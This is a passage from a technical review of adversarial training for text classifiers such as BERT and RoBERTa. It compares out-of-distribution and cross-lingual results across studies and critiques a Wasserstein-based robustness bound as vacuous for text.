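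More careful text changes give better results. Yoo and Qi tested their A2T attack on two shifts other than those to Yelp. In one, they trained on Yelp and tested on IMDB. In the other, they trained on SNLI, an inference dataset based on photo captions, and tested on MNLI, which covers many genres. The table shows the change in OOD accuracy relative to standard training, in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

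| Training | Yelp to IMDB, BERT | Yelp to IMDB, RoBERTa | SNLI to MNLI, BERT | SNLI to MNLI, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | +0.93 | −0.08 | +0.45 | +0.22 |
| A2T-MLM | −3.30 | −1.50 | −2.41 | −2.84 |
| SSMBA | +0.23 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
| back-translation | +0.46 | −0.18 | −0.52 | −0.96 |

With the Yelp tests included, A2T improved OOD accuracy in six of eight cases. The gains were mostly below half a point, and the 2.15-point loss from MR to Yelp cancels them out in the average. When models were trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI, A2T slightly lowered in-distribution accuracy for both models but raised OOD accuracy, so perturbing text doesn't always harm performance on new sources.

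SSMBA and back-translation each improved only two of the eight cases, although SSMBA was designed for unfamiliar data. A2T-MLM improved one. Since A2T and A2T-MLM differ mainly in the source of their substitute words, the quality of the substitutes seems to matter more than whether training perturbs the text.

### From English to other languages

A multilingual model can learn a task from English examples and then perform it in a language for which it has no labelled examples. This is called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. It works because pretraining gives words with similar meanings, such as *this* and the French *ceci*, similar internal vectors in different languages. The match is imperfect. Huang, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning via Robust Training*, treat the mismatch as a perturbation:

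$$\delta=E_{\text{English}}-E_{\text{French}}$$

Here each $E$ holds the vectors for one version of a sentence. If $\delta$ is small but the model gives the two versions different labels, then $\delta$ has the effect of an unintended adversarial perturbation. A model whose labels stay the same under all small perturbations should therefore transfer better. This argument requires both versions to have the same word order.

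Huang and colleagues fine-tuned multilingual BERT on English data with either adversarial noise, random noise, or extra copies of each text with words replaced by random synonyms. Their formulas add the noise to the encoder's output vectors, which already combine information from the whole sentence, so the results are only indirect evidence about perturbing token embeddings. They tuned the size of the noise on English data and averaged the results of ten runs.

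PAWS-X tests paraphrase recognition in seven languages, and XNLI tests inference in fifteen. The table gives percentage accuracy on English and the average over the other languages.

| Training | PAWS-X, English | PAWS-X, six others | XNLI, English | XNLI, fourteen others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 93.7 | 81.7 | 82.3 | 64.8 |
| adversarial noise | 93.7 | 82.4 | 81.9 | 64.9 |
| random noise | 94.5 | 84.1 | 82.6 | 64.8 |
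| synonyms | 93.5 | 84.1 | 81.0 | 66.6 |

Adversarial noise was the least effective of the three methods on PAWS-X and made no real difference on XNLI. Synonyms helped on both. On XNLI they lowered English accuracy by 1.3 points but raised accuracy in the other languages by 1.7, so the gain can't come from the model being better overall.

Synonyms helped most in languages unlike English. On PAWS-X, they raised accuracy by 4.0 points in Japanese and 4.1 in Korean but only 0.6 in Spanish. Random noise was less dependable, lowering XNLI accuracy by 2.5 points in Thai, where synonyms raised it by 2.7.

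The synonym method also gives the model up to ten extra copies of each text, and this extra training data might help regardless of what the copies contain. To check this, Huang and colleagues randomly swapped neighbouring words in the copies instead of substituting synonyms. Average accuracy over the six other PAWS-X languages was 82.5% with these copies, so extra copies explain at most about a third of the gain from synonyms. Random swapping did as well as adversarial noise, which suggests that the search for harmful directions contributed very little here.

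Huang and colleagues argue that adversarial noise helps less because languages do not differ in ways designed to fool a classifier, so preparing for an average perturbation is more useful than preparing for the worst. They suspect that using synonyms worked better on XNLI because the region where a model must be robust is shaped more like the convex hull of a word's neighbours than like a ball. Their experiments are consistent with both explanations but don't test either separately.

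### Stronger models

The gains with BERT may not carry over to better pretrained models. In *ROAST*, Kim, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa-large on SST-2 and tested it on five other sentiment datasets, with three runs per method. They also measured accuracy on hard texts, including TextFooler attacks prepared against other models and examples people wrote to fool a classifier. The table gives percentage accuracy.

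| Training | SST-2 | Five other datasets | Hard texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 96.29 | 91.79 | 66.30 |
| one-step embedding perturbation | 96.48 | 91.75 | 69.90 |
| FreeLB | 96.33 | 91.94 | 70.06 |
| SMART | 96.86 | 91.49 | 70.09 |
| random word dropping | 96.44 | 89.95 | 69.46 |
| penalty for moving away from pretrained parameters | 96.60 | 92.15 | 70.86 |
| ROAST | 96.87 | 92.38 | 72.57 |

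With this model, the three embedding methods changed accuracy on ordinary text from new sources (OOD accuracy) by at most 0.3 points, about the size of the variation between runs. They raised accuracy on difficult and altered text by almost four points.

ROAST, which had the best OOD accuracy, combines a one-step embedding perturbation with selective updating. During training it adds up each parameter's squared gradients and mostly updates the parameters with the highest totals, which keeps the rest of the model close to its pretrained state. Much of the benefit on unfamiliar data may come from preserving what the model learned in pretraining. Penalising movement away from the pretrained parameters, with no perturbation, gained 0.36 points, compared with 0.59 for ROAST. *SAFT* (2024), which updates only a few important parameters and uses no adversarial training, also supports this explanation.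 It improved average OOD performance over ordinary fine-tuning on BOSS with models that included a three-billion-parameter T5.

On hard sentiment shifts, the gain from switching to a larger model is many times larger than any gain from perturbing embeddings. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old, scored 74.5% on DynaSent and 68.3% on SemEval with only an instruction, while T5 trained with FreeLB scored 47.9% on each. However, these test sets may have been in GPT-3.5's training data, and the model did worse than the smaller ones at finding names.

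Work from 2026 has added little direct evidence. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* reports a tie between FreeLB and a penalty that takes less compute, but it tested each in a bundle with measures against bias, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the perturbations. The reranker experiments of Tamber and colleagues are a cleaner test, but the differences were below one point.

The table below lists the OOD results, with score changes in points relative to ordinary training. Only the studies by Altinisik and colleagues and by Tamber and colleagues searched for adversarial perturbations in both embeddings and text.

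| Study | Shift | Model | Result | Both spaces? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altinisik and colleagues | film reviews to Yelp | BERT | PGD-AT +0.9 and +1.1; A2T −1.3 and −3.4 | yes |
| Tamber and colleagues | seven new retrieval collections | 0.6-billion-parameter reranker | embeddings +0.6; gradient-guided swaps +0.1; simple edits +0.9 | yes |
| Huang and colleagues | English to other languages | multilingual BERT | PAWS-X: adversarial noise +0.8, synonyms +2.4; XNLI: no change, +1.7 | yes, but random synonyms and noise after the encoder |
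| Yuan and colleagues | fifteen hard shifts | T5 and DeBERTa | FreeLB better on 9 of 15; EDA better on 2 of 6 | yes, but random text changes |
| Kim and colleagues | SST-2 to five sentiment datasets | RoBERTa-large | FreeLB +0.2; word dropping −1.8 | yes, but random text changes |
| Yi and colleagues | eight shifts of source or genre | BERT-base | better on 6 (norm limit) or 7 (per-entry limit) | embeddings only |
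| Cheng and colleagues | SQuAD 2.0 to BioASQ, SST-2 to IMDB | BERT-base | random noise better on both; worst-case noise better on BioASQ, mixed on IMDB | embeddings only |
| Yoo and Qi | four shifts in sentiment and inference | BERT and RoBERTa | A2T better in 6 of 8 cases; SSMBA in 2 of 8 | text only |

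## From local robustness to shifted data

Yi and colleagues tested BERT on new sources and genres to check their own theorem, which is the main theoretical argument that adversarial training should improve OOD accuracy. If a new source is close enough to the training source, each of its texts lies near a training text, so a model whose loss barely changes near its training texts should also have a low loss on the new ones. This reasoning works for small shifts, but a real change of genre is not a small shift, and for text the guarantee is far too weak to be useful.

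### Measuring the size of a shift

The theorem measures how far apart two sources are using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that texts must move to turn one source into the other. Suppose each text is a single number. Half of the training source's texts are at 0 and half are at 1, while in a new source half are at 0.1 and half are at 1.3. Moving the texts at 0 to 0.1 and those at 1 to 1.3 gives an average move of 0.2. Moving those at 0 to 1.3 and those at 1 to 0.1 gives an average of 1.1, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.2.

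Theorem 1 uses a stricter version, $W_\infty$, which is the longest move instead of the average. In the example it is 0.3. If a new source matches the training source except that one text in 100 has moved by 10, the average move is 0.1, but $W_\infty$ is 10. A small $W_\infty$ therefore means that every text in the new source has a close counterpart in the training source. For texts with many coordinates, the theorem measures each move by the largest change in any single coordinate.

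### The theorem

Let $\ell(x)$ be the trained model's loss on a text with embeddings $x$. Yi and colleagues call a model input-robust if small perturbations change this loss only slightly, on average over the $n$ training texts:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 2r}\big|\ell(x_i+\delta)-\ell(x_i)\big|\;\le\;\gamma$$

Here $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest entry of the perturbation, ignoring its sign, and $\gamma$ is the average change in loss at the most sensitive point of each ball. If this holds, then with probability at least $1-\eta$,

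$$\left|\max_{W_\infty(P,Q)\le r}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell]-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(x_i)\right|\;\le\;\gamma+M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{2D/r^2+1}\log 2+2\log(1/\eta)}{n}}$$

The left side compares the average loss on the worst source $Q$ within a distance $r$ of the training source $P$ with the average loss on the training texts. On the right, $M$ is the largest possible loss, $d$ is the number of coordinates in a text, and $D$ is the diameter of the data, which is the greatest distance between two texts, measured by adding up the differences in all their coordinates.

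Ignoring the square root for now, suppose a sentiment classifier has an average training loss of 0.10 and $\gamma$ is 0.05. Its average loss on any source within $r$ is then at most 0.15. With two labels, every wrong prediction has a loss of at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so the classifier gets at most 22% of examples from the new source wrong.

Adversarial training affects the bound through $\gamma$. If the average worst-case loss at a radius of $2r$ is $\kappa$, the ordinary training loss is at most $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ is at most $2\kappa$. The loss on the shifted source is then at most $3\kappa$ plus the square-root term. The bound doesn't include the model's parameter count, which Yi and colleagues present as an advantage over earlier bounds that grow with model size.

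### Why the loss stays low nearby

The proof starts from an exact equality. The worst source within $W_\infty$ distance $r$ is the one that moves every text to the most harmful point within $r$ of it. The worst average loss over nearby sources is therefore the same as the average worst-case loss over small perturbations:

$$\max_{W_\infty(P,Q)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le r}\ell(x+\delta)\Big]$$

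The right side averages over the whole training source, but training uses only a sample from it. To account for this difference, the proof divides the space of possible texts into cells no wider than $r$. Suppose $r$ is 0.1 and one cell runs from 0.4 to 0.5. A training text lies at 0.42, and a new text from the same source lies at 0.48. The shift moves the new text to 0.58, which is 0.16 from the training text. The cell and the shift each contribute at most $r$ to this distance, so it can never exceed $2r$, which is why the theorem requires robustness at $2r$.

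The square root term accounts for the remaining error, which arises because the share of training texts in a cell may differ from the cell's true probability, and some cells contain no training text. This error can be larger when there are more cells, and the large power in the formula is an upper limit on their number.

Yi and colleagues also prove a version for $W_2$, which measures the root-mean-square distance that texts move and so allows a few to move far. But this version requires robustness at a radius of $2r/\gamma$. With $r=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.05$, the radius is 4 instead of 0.2. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the ball of this radius grows until it contains all the data, and they note that the model's output must then be almost constant.

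### The number of cells

BERT-base uses 768 numbers per token, so a 128-token text has $d=98{,}304$ coordinates. If $D=1$ and $r=0.1$, the exponent is $2/0.01+1=201$, and the formula allows for $(2d)^{201}\approx 10^{1064}$ cells. With 25,000 training texts, the square-root term is more than $10^{529}$ times the largest possible loss. Reducing the term below that loss would take about $10^{1064}$ texts.

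The diameter and radius in this calculation are both generous, since more realistic values would give more cells. A diameter of 1 means that any two texts differ by at most 0.00001 per coordinate on average. For a comparison of BERT with an untrained model, Yi and colleagues drew the untrained model's parameters from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.02. At that scale, two unrelated 128-token texts would be about 2,200 apart. Yi and colleagues' per-entry limit for BERT was 0.001, which corresponds to $r=0.0005$ because the theorem needs robustness at $2r$. With that radius, and the diameter still at 1, the exponent is 8,000,001 and the number of cells has about 42 million digits.

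The exponent also appears to be wrong. Yi and colleagues take it from a covering result in an earlier edition of Vershynin's *High-Dimensional Probability*. In the current edition, Vershynin (2025) proves that $N^k$ balls of radius $1/\sqrt k$ can cover a shape with $N$ corners that fits inside a ball of radius 1. Applied here, this gives an exponent of $(D/r)^2$, rounded up, instead of $2D/r^2+1$. The difference matters because $D$ and $r$ are both lengths, so the printed exponent depends on the units, and a change of units can't make a model generalise better. Multiplying every embedding by 10 leaves $D/r$ unchanged but cuts the printed exponent from 201 to 21.

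With the corrected exponent of 100, there are about $10^{529}$ cells. Fewer cells are enough because the theorem measures moves by their largest coordinate. We can measure all texts from one fixed text and round every coordinate towards zero to a multiple of $r/2$. The rounded coordinates then contain at most $2D/r=20$ steps of size $r/2$ in total, which gives at most $196{,}609^{20}$ cells, or about $10^{106}$. The original figure greatly overstates the number of cells needed, but even the smaller number makes the guarantee useless for any real dataset.

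The true gap between the two losses may be small even though the upper bound is uninformative, so the bound is not evidence that adversarial training fails on new sources. The equality at the start of the proof also holds without any cells, and held-out data could replace the cell-counting step. With 25,000 held-out texts, a standard inequality shows with 95% confidence that the measured average worst-case loss is within $0.009M$ of the average over the whole source. But gradient search finds a harmful perturbation that may not be the worst one, so it can underestimate the worst-case loss. A guarantee would need a proven upper limit on the loss in each ball.

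### Bounds that avoid counting every cell

Later theory depends less on the number of cells, which Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022) call "prohibitively large" in many applications. In *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, their bound for in-distribution data depends mainly on how many cells the training examples occupy. The total number of cells enters only through its logarithm, which for $10^{1064}$ cells is about 2,450.

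This is a large improvement, but it is not enough here. With 25,000 texts at 95% confidence, the sampling error in the simpler bound is below the largest possible loss only if all the texts fall into a single cell. The bound works better for data that cluster in a few places, as several of the paper's datasets did.

*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) offers a related solution. Its theory can replace the full number of coordinates with the data's intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which the data vary. If texts varied in only 20 directions and each direction needed ten cells, there would be $10^{20}$ cells. In the same analysis, robustness on test data typically requires a larger radius in training than in testing, but too large a training radius may harm performance on unaltered data.

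Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, avoid cells altogether. They study training that minimises the worst average loss over all distributions within a radius $\rho$ of the training sample. Older results required $\rho$ to shrink no faster than $n^{-1/d}$, so with 98,304 coordinates, halving the radius would take $2^{98{,}304}$ times as much data. Le and Malick prove a guarantee for radii that shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. For suitable radii, part of $\rho$ makes up for the limited sample and the rest covers a shift:

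$$\text{worst loss within }\rho\text{ of the sample}\;\ge\;\text{worst loss within }\rho-\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}\text{ of the true source}$$

However, $\alpha$ depends on the model. For a typical neural network, it includes a term that grows with the square root of the number of parameters. That square root is about 10,500 for BERT-base, whereas $\sqrt n$ is only 158 for 25,000 texts. Le and Malick's result thus avoids the exponential dependence on dimension but, unlike Yi and colleagues' result, depends on model size. The guarantee also becomes trivial when the radius exceeds a critical value, because the worst-case loss for some models then equals the largest loss anywhere.

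### Labels and the search for the worst point

Theorem 1 allows the texts to differ between sources but assumes that the labelling rule stays the same. If one website labels "It was fine" as positive and another labels it as negative, the model cannot be right on both, however stable its predictions are around that text. The theorem also requires the original label to be correct throughout the ball, and this condition fails if the ball includes a word of opposite meaning.

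Le and Malick's framework can allow for label changes by adding a fixed amount to the distance whenever a label flips. If each flip adds 2 and the radius is 0.1, up to 5% of the labels can be flipped in the worst-case distribution. This protects against some changes in the labelling rule, but someone has to choose the amount added per flip.

A separate theorem by Yi and colleagues shows that adversarial training finds a model with nearly the lowest possible worst-case loss. It assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, meaning that inside the ball the loss is shaped like a dome, so gradient ascent reliably reaches its single peak. They consider this assumption reasonable for small perturbations, but it fails even for the toy sentiment classifier with its two-number embeddings. Lowering the first number of *good* by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.016, and lowering it by another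 0.1 raises the loss by a further 0.022. On a dome, the second increase would be smaller. The proof therefore doesn't cover the toy model, although gradient ascent still works there because lowering the score always raises the loss.

The same theorem assumes that every set of parameters at which the gradient vanishes is a global minimum, so training can't get stuck elsewhere. Some theory and experiments support this assumption for networks with far more parameters than training examples. Theorem 1 needs neither assumption and applies to any input-robust model, however it became robust.

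### What a radius means when embeddings can change

The theorem also assumes a distance fixed in advance. Pixel values have a fixed scale, but a language model learns its embeddings, and fine-tuning can change them. Suppose we multiply all the embeddings in the toy model by 10 and reduce its multiplier from 3 to 0.3. Its predictions on real text stay exactly the same, but it now looks more robust at a radius of 0.1. Moving *good* by that distance lowered the probability of a positive review from 95.3% to 93.7% before the change, and lowers it only to 95.1% afterwards.

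The distance between film and restaurant reviews also grows tenfold, so the larger embeddings give no extra protection against that shift. A radius is therefore meaningful only relative to the distances between texts.

Normalisation can fix the scale, but only if it happens before the perturbation. Transformers contain layer normalisation, which Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, write as

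$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=g\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+b$$

For each token, $\mu$ is the mean of the vector's entries and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The vectors $g$ and $b$ are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. With $g=1$ and $b=0$, the vectors (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so the original scale disappears.

Normalisation makes the problem worse if it comes after the perturbation. Adding 0.3 to the middle entry of (1, 2, 3) moves the normalised middle entry from 0 to 0.24, but adding 0.3 to the middle entry of (10, 20, 30) moves it only to 0.02. Enlarging the embeddings can therefore weaken the perturbation's effect without any change to later weights. Miyato and colleagues avoided this by normalising the embeddings before perturbing them. Continuous adversarial training instead sets the radius as a percentage of the average embedding length.

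Neither solution holds the relative positions of words constant. In Miyato and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training pushed *bad* down the list of *good*'s nearest neighbours, so it changed the distances the theorem would use. Freezing the embedding matrix before collecting the training data would satisfy the theorem's conditions, because training could then change only the later layers.

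A similar scale problem appeared in image experiments by Yi and colleagues, who trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on corrupted versions of the test images. The table gives percentage accuracy at the strongest level of corruption.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Norm limit | Per-entry limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 34.75 | 70.39 | 80.18 |
| JPEG compression | 75.84 | 89.52 | 89.36 |
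| fog | 67.03 | 51.08 | 41.00 |
| low contrast | 36.83 | 19.49 | 16.10 |
| average of 15 corruptions | 57.75 | 71.00 | 73.78 |

Adversarial training helped greatly with noise, which resembles the perturbations it uses, but made the network much worse on fog and low contrast. Yi and colleagues suggest that these two corruptions narrow the range of pixel values, so a fixed perturbation radius becomes large relative to the image. Smaller radii did better on them. But on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, adversarial training improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions.

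Normalisation can also limit how much a network amplifies a shift. For transformers that normalise both the input and the output of each module, Kan and colleagues bound the Wasserstein distance between two sources after the last layer by a multiple of the distance between the inputs, plus a constant. For a 12-layer model with 128 tokens of 768 dimensions and scale parameters of 1, the constant is at least 15,000. The constant remains even when the two sources are identical and the true distance is zero, so we can't use this bound to show that small shifts stay small.

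### Is a change of genre a small move?

Swapping even one word is a large move in embedding space compared with the per-entry limit of 0.001 that Yi and colleagues used. At the scale of their untrained model, two random tokens have about a 3% chance of being within 0.001 of each other in any one coordinate, and practically no chance of being that close in all 768. Pretraining moves the embeddings, but probably doesn't bring many different words that close together. Yi and colleagues also used a norm limit of 1.0, which is looser. At the same scale, two random tokens are about 0.78 apart in norm, so this limit allows one typical swap but not two.

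If no two tokens are within $r$ of each other in every coordinate, Theorem 1 doesn't cover any change of wording, because the only real text within $r$ of a given text is the text itself. A new source is then within $W_\infty$ distance $r$ of the training source only if it contains the same texts in the same proportions, which means the data hasn't shifted. The theorem therefore can't explain why BERT did better on letters and face-to-face conversations after training on perturbed telephone calls.

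A change of genre replaces most of the words. If every word in a text changed to one with a cosine similarity of 0.8, the text would move by about 63% of its norm. If the new words were unrelated to the old ones, it would move by about 141%. Miyato and colleagues got good results with a radius of about 2%. The Wasserstein distance pairs new texts with old ones so as to minimise the average distance between them, which reduces the shift a little, but few restaurant reviews resemble any film review word by word.

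Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't apply to sources far from the training data, and give the example of photographs and cartoons of the same objects, which differ in most of their pixels. A radius large enough to include such a shift would require the loss to be stable over such a large region that the bound would be vacuous. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) also distinguishes attacks that can change each input only slightly, which always stay within a small Wasserstein ball, from shifts that can move the data arbitrarily far and need different assumptions.

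Part of the difficulty is choosing how to measure distance. Two restaurant reviews can express the same opinion in different words, and a good sentiment classifier should treat them as close. A position-by-position distance between token embeddings doesn't capture that similarity. A distance between the model's later internal features might, but those features depend on training even more than the embeddings do.

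Yi and colleagues also prove a result about pretraining that uses total variation, the measure in Hu and colleagues' bound for generated prompts. If a pretrained model has a worst-case loss of at most $\kappa$ on sources near its pretraining data, its loss on sources near the fine-tuning data is at most $\kappa+2M\,\mathrm{TV}$, where $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation between the pretraining and fine-tuning data. The bound exceeds $M$, the largest possible loss, once $\mathrm{TV}$ passes one half. Total variation ignores how similar two texts are, so two sources with no text in common have a total variation of 1 even if each text in one differs from a text in the other by a single comma.

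### Perturbations shared across a source

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* that the usual perturbations are the wrong kind for large shifts. Adversarial training normally computes a separate perturbation for each example, but a change of data source often affects many examples in the same way. For example, photographs taken in snow share a white background, and sketches lack colour.

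Wang and colleagues first tested ordinary adversarial training on four image collections, training on some domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and testing on another. With fixed settings, average accuracy rose only from 71.1% to 71.2%. It rose by 1.8 points on one collection but fell by 2.5 on another. There, they also tried larger perturbations. Accuracy fell sharply when each image had its own perturbation, but stayed higher when all images from a domain shared one.

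Their two methods build on this. Multiple-perturbation adversarial training (MAT) learns several perturbations for each training domain, usually 5 to 20, and adds the same weighted mixture of them to every image in the domain. Low-rank decomposed adversarial training (LDAT) learns one perturbation per domain and restricts it to a simple pattern by writing it as the product of two thin matrices. For a 100 × 100 image and a rank of 10, the two matrices hold 2,000 numbers per colour channel, instead of the 10,000 in an unrestricted perturbation.

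The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with settings tuned for each method. Coloured MNIST is an artificial set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label in training but misleads the model in testing.

| Training | Five collections | Coloured MNIST | Four others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 63.9 | 28.1 | 72.9 |
| separate perturbations | 63.7 | 29.1 | 72.4 |
| MAT | 72.2 | 65.4 | 73.9 |
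| LDAT | 69.1 | 52.5 | 73.3 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from Coloured MNIST, where Wang and colleagues chose the settings using the test domain and MAT's accuracy has a reported uncertainty of 8.1 points. On the other four datasets, MAT gained 1.0 point over ordinary training and LDAT gained 0.4, while separate perturbations lost 0.5. The results favour shared perturbations, but the advantage on realistic images is small.

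A theorem accompanying the experiments concerns a linear classifier that tells cows from camels, where cows are mostly on grass and camels mostly in the desert. Under ordinary training, a lower bound on the classifier's reliance on the background rises as the link between animal and background gets stronger. With a shared perturbation, under certain conditions, the bound doesn't keep rising. Wang and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies less on the background, but it could still rely on it heavily, because a lower bound limits only how small that reliance can be.

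*On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) develops a similar method with domain-specific perturbations. It reports gains both when misleading correlations change between domains and when new domains contain unfamiliar features.

The closest equivalent for text might be a single vector, representing the style of the source, added to every token in every film review. Wang and colleagues tested only images, where a pixel's position has a stable meaning and backgrounds form repeated patterns. The tenth word of one review has no particular connection to the tenth word of another, so a shared perturbation that varied by position would make less sense. Learning a separate perturbation for each source also requires knowing the source of each training text. With only one source, the method could still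 learn a shared perturbation but would have no examples of how sources differ.

### Embeddings or words?

None of this theory favours perturbing embeddings over perturbing words. The central equality needs only a distance measure and a model whose worst-case loss is small within a given radius. Le and Malick's results allow discrete data, with distance measured as the number of positions at which two examples differ. Under that measure, a radius of 3 covers any source whose texts each differ from a training-source text in at most three tokens. Training on the most harmful word swaps would make a model robust to such changes, so the Wasserstein argument supports input-space training too. However, counting positions handles insertions as badly as comparing embeddings column by column does.

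Wang and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle the question either, because the separate and shared perturbations they compare both change pixels. A method for text could share changes across a source in embedding space, for example by adding one vector to all the embeddings, or in input space, for example by replacing the same words throughout.

To rank the two spaces, researchers would need to measure a real shift in each, such as the one from film reviews to restaurant reviews, and divide it by the largest radius at which a model can still classify its training texts well. The theoretical case for embedding space would be stronger if this ratio were smaller there than in a space of word edits. Yi and colleagues measured neither the shift nor the radius for text.

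## Competing explanations of the accuracy gains

Changing the source of texts moves them much further than PGD-AT or FreeLB moves embeddings, so the Wasserstein argument can't explain why these methods made some models more accurate. Researchers have suggested other causes: a smoother loss, protection against overfitting that random noise would also give, labels that stay valid, more specialised neurons, and the discreteness of text.

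### A penalty on steep loss

A model that fits a small training set too closely can depend on incidental details of the texts, so its loss rises steeply when those texts are changed slightly. Adversarial training may improve accuracy by discouraging this kind of overfitting.

Over a short distance, the loss is almost linear. A perturbation $\delta$ therefore changes it by about $\langle g,\delta\rangle$, where $g$ is the gradient and the brackets mean the sum of the products of matching entries. Among perturbations of length $\epsilon$, the one that points along the gradient gives the largest sum, which is $\epsilon\|g\|$. Hence

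$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(X+\delta)\;\approx\;L(X)+\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\langle g,\delta\rangle\;=\;L(X)+\epsilon\|g\|$$

Training on the worst-case loss is thus roughly the same as ordinary training with a penalty on the gradient norm, weighted by the radius. In the toy sentiment model, the gradient for "a good film" has norm 0.246. At a radius of 0.01, the formula predicts a loss increase of 0.0025, which matches the exact value. At a radius of 0.1, it predicts 0.025, but the true increase is 0.032 because the loss curves upwards.

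Zhu and colleagues looked for this flattening in RoBERTa-large. They ran 2,000 PGD steps around each development example that all the models had classified correctly, and recorded the largest increase in loss. The table gives the median increase, in ten-thousandths, and each model's score on the task.

| Training | RTE: increase | RTE: score | CoLA: increase | CoLA: score | MRPC: increase | MRPC: score |
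|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 5.1 | 86.69 | 6.1 | 69.91 | 102 | 91.67 |
| PGD | 4.7 | 87.41 | 128.2 | 70.84 | 57 | 91.17 |
| FreeLB | 3.0 | 89.21 | 1.4 | 71.40 | 36 | 91.17 |

FreeLB produced the flattest loss on all three tasks and the best score on two, which Zhu and colleagues take as support for the smoothing explanation. But on CoLA, the loss around each example rose 21 times as much after PGD training as after ordinary training, and the PGD model still scored higher. On MRPC, both adversarial methods flattened the loss without improving accuracy, although the half-point drop is only about two examples.

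A loss can also be flat just because the model is confident. Doubling the toy model's multiplier from 3 to 6 makes its score twice as sensitive to the embeddings. But it also raises the probability of a positive review to 99.8%, where small changes in the score barely affect the loss, so the gradient norm falls from 0.246 to 0.026. A model can therefore reduce the gradient penalty on texts it already classifies correctly without making its predictions more stable.

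### Smoothing in one variable

The regression line $y=\theta x$ of Altinisik and colleagues, with the same perturbation $\delta$ added to every $x$, also shows how PGD-AT and LDS differ. Suppose there are ten points, five at (1, 0.5) and five at (−1, −0.5). The sums of $x$ and $y$ are both zero, the sum of $x^2$ is 10 and the sum of $xy$ is 5. With $\delta=0.5$, the best slopes are

$$\theta_{\text{ordinary}}=\frac{5}{10}=0.5,\qquad \theta_{\text{PGD}}=\frac{2\times5}{10+12.5}=0.444,\qquad \theta_{\text{LDS}}=\frac{5}{10+2.5}=0.4$$

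The 12.5 is the sum of $(x+\delta)^2$. LDS penalises the change in the prediction, which is $\theta\delta$ for every point, so it adds $10\times0.25\,\theta^2=2.5\,\theta^2$ to the squared error, which makes it exactly ridge regression. When the sums of $x$ and $y$ are zero, PGD-AT is also ridge regression, with half the penalty. Halving the weight of the LDS penalty would then give the same slope as PGD-AT, so in this model the two methods differ only in the strength of the penalty.

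Altinisik and colleagues deduce from their formulas that LDS returns to the ordinary estimate when label noise is severe. This doesn't follow, because label noise changes $y$, which appears only in the numerators. If noise raised the sum of $xy$ from 5 to 7, the ordinary slope would be 0.7 and the LDS slope 0.56, still 80% of it. In a simulation with 25 runs per method, LDS did come closer to the true slope at the higher of two noise levels, but the algorithm there recomputed $\delta$ instead of keeping it fixed.

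A real adversary would also choose the direction of $\delta$ separately for each point, and this changes the result for PGD-AT. At a slope of 0.5, the line passes through all ten points, and the worst perturbation creates an error of 0.25 at each. The clean and perturbed squared errors add up to 0.0625 per point. At a slope of 0.444 they add up to 0.080, so the best slope stays at 0.5. The LDS penalty is the same whichever way each point moves, so its best slope is still 0.4. On these noise-free points, then, perturbing against the label leaves the best slope unchanged, while the smoothness penalty always flattens the line. This fits PGD-AT's better results on Yelp, but only loosely, because flattening a classifier's scores doesn't by itself change which label scores highest.

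### Are worst-case directions necessary?

If smoothing is the cause, random noise should be a poor substitute for a gradient search. Random noise is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, so its first-order effect averages to zero. A penalty on the squared change in the model's output does keep a first-order effect. Hua, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization*, show that with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ per entry, this penalty is approximately

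$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(X+\delta)-f(X)\|^2\approx\sigma^2\|J\|^2$$

where $J$ is the gradient of the output. At the same length, however, random noise is much weaker than a worst-case perturbation. In a text with $D$ numbers, it changes the output by a typical $1/\sqrt D$ of the worst-case amount. For 128 tokens in BERT-base, that is about 1/314.

Miyato and colleagues gave this reason for using adversarial perturbations, and their controls support it. On DBpedia, where a model sorts Wikipedia pages into 14 categories, random noise reduced the error from 0.90% to 0.85%, while adversarial training reduced it to 0.79% and virtual adversarial training to 0.76%. On IMDB, random noise did better when training also used unlabelled reviews. It reduced the error to 6.78%, an improvement about two-fifths as large as that from virtual adversarial training.

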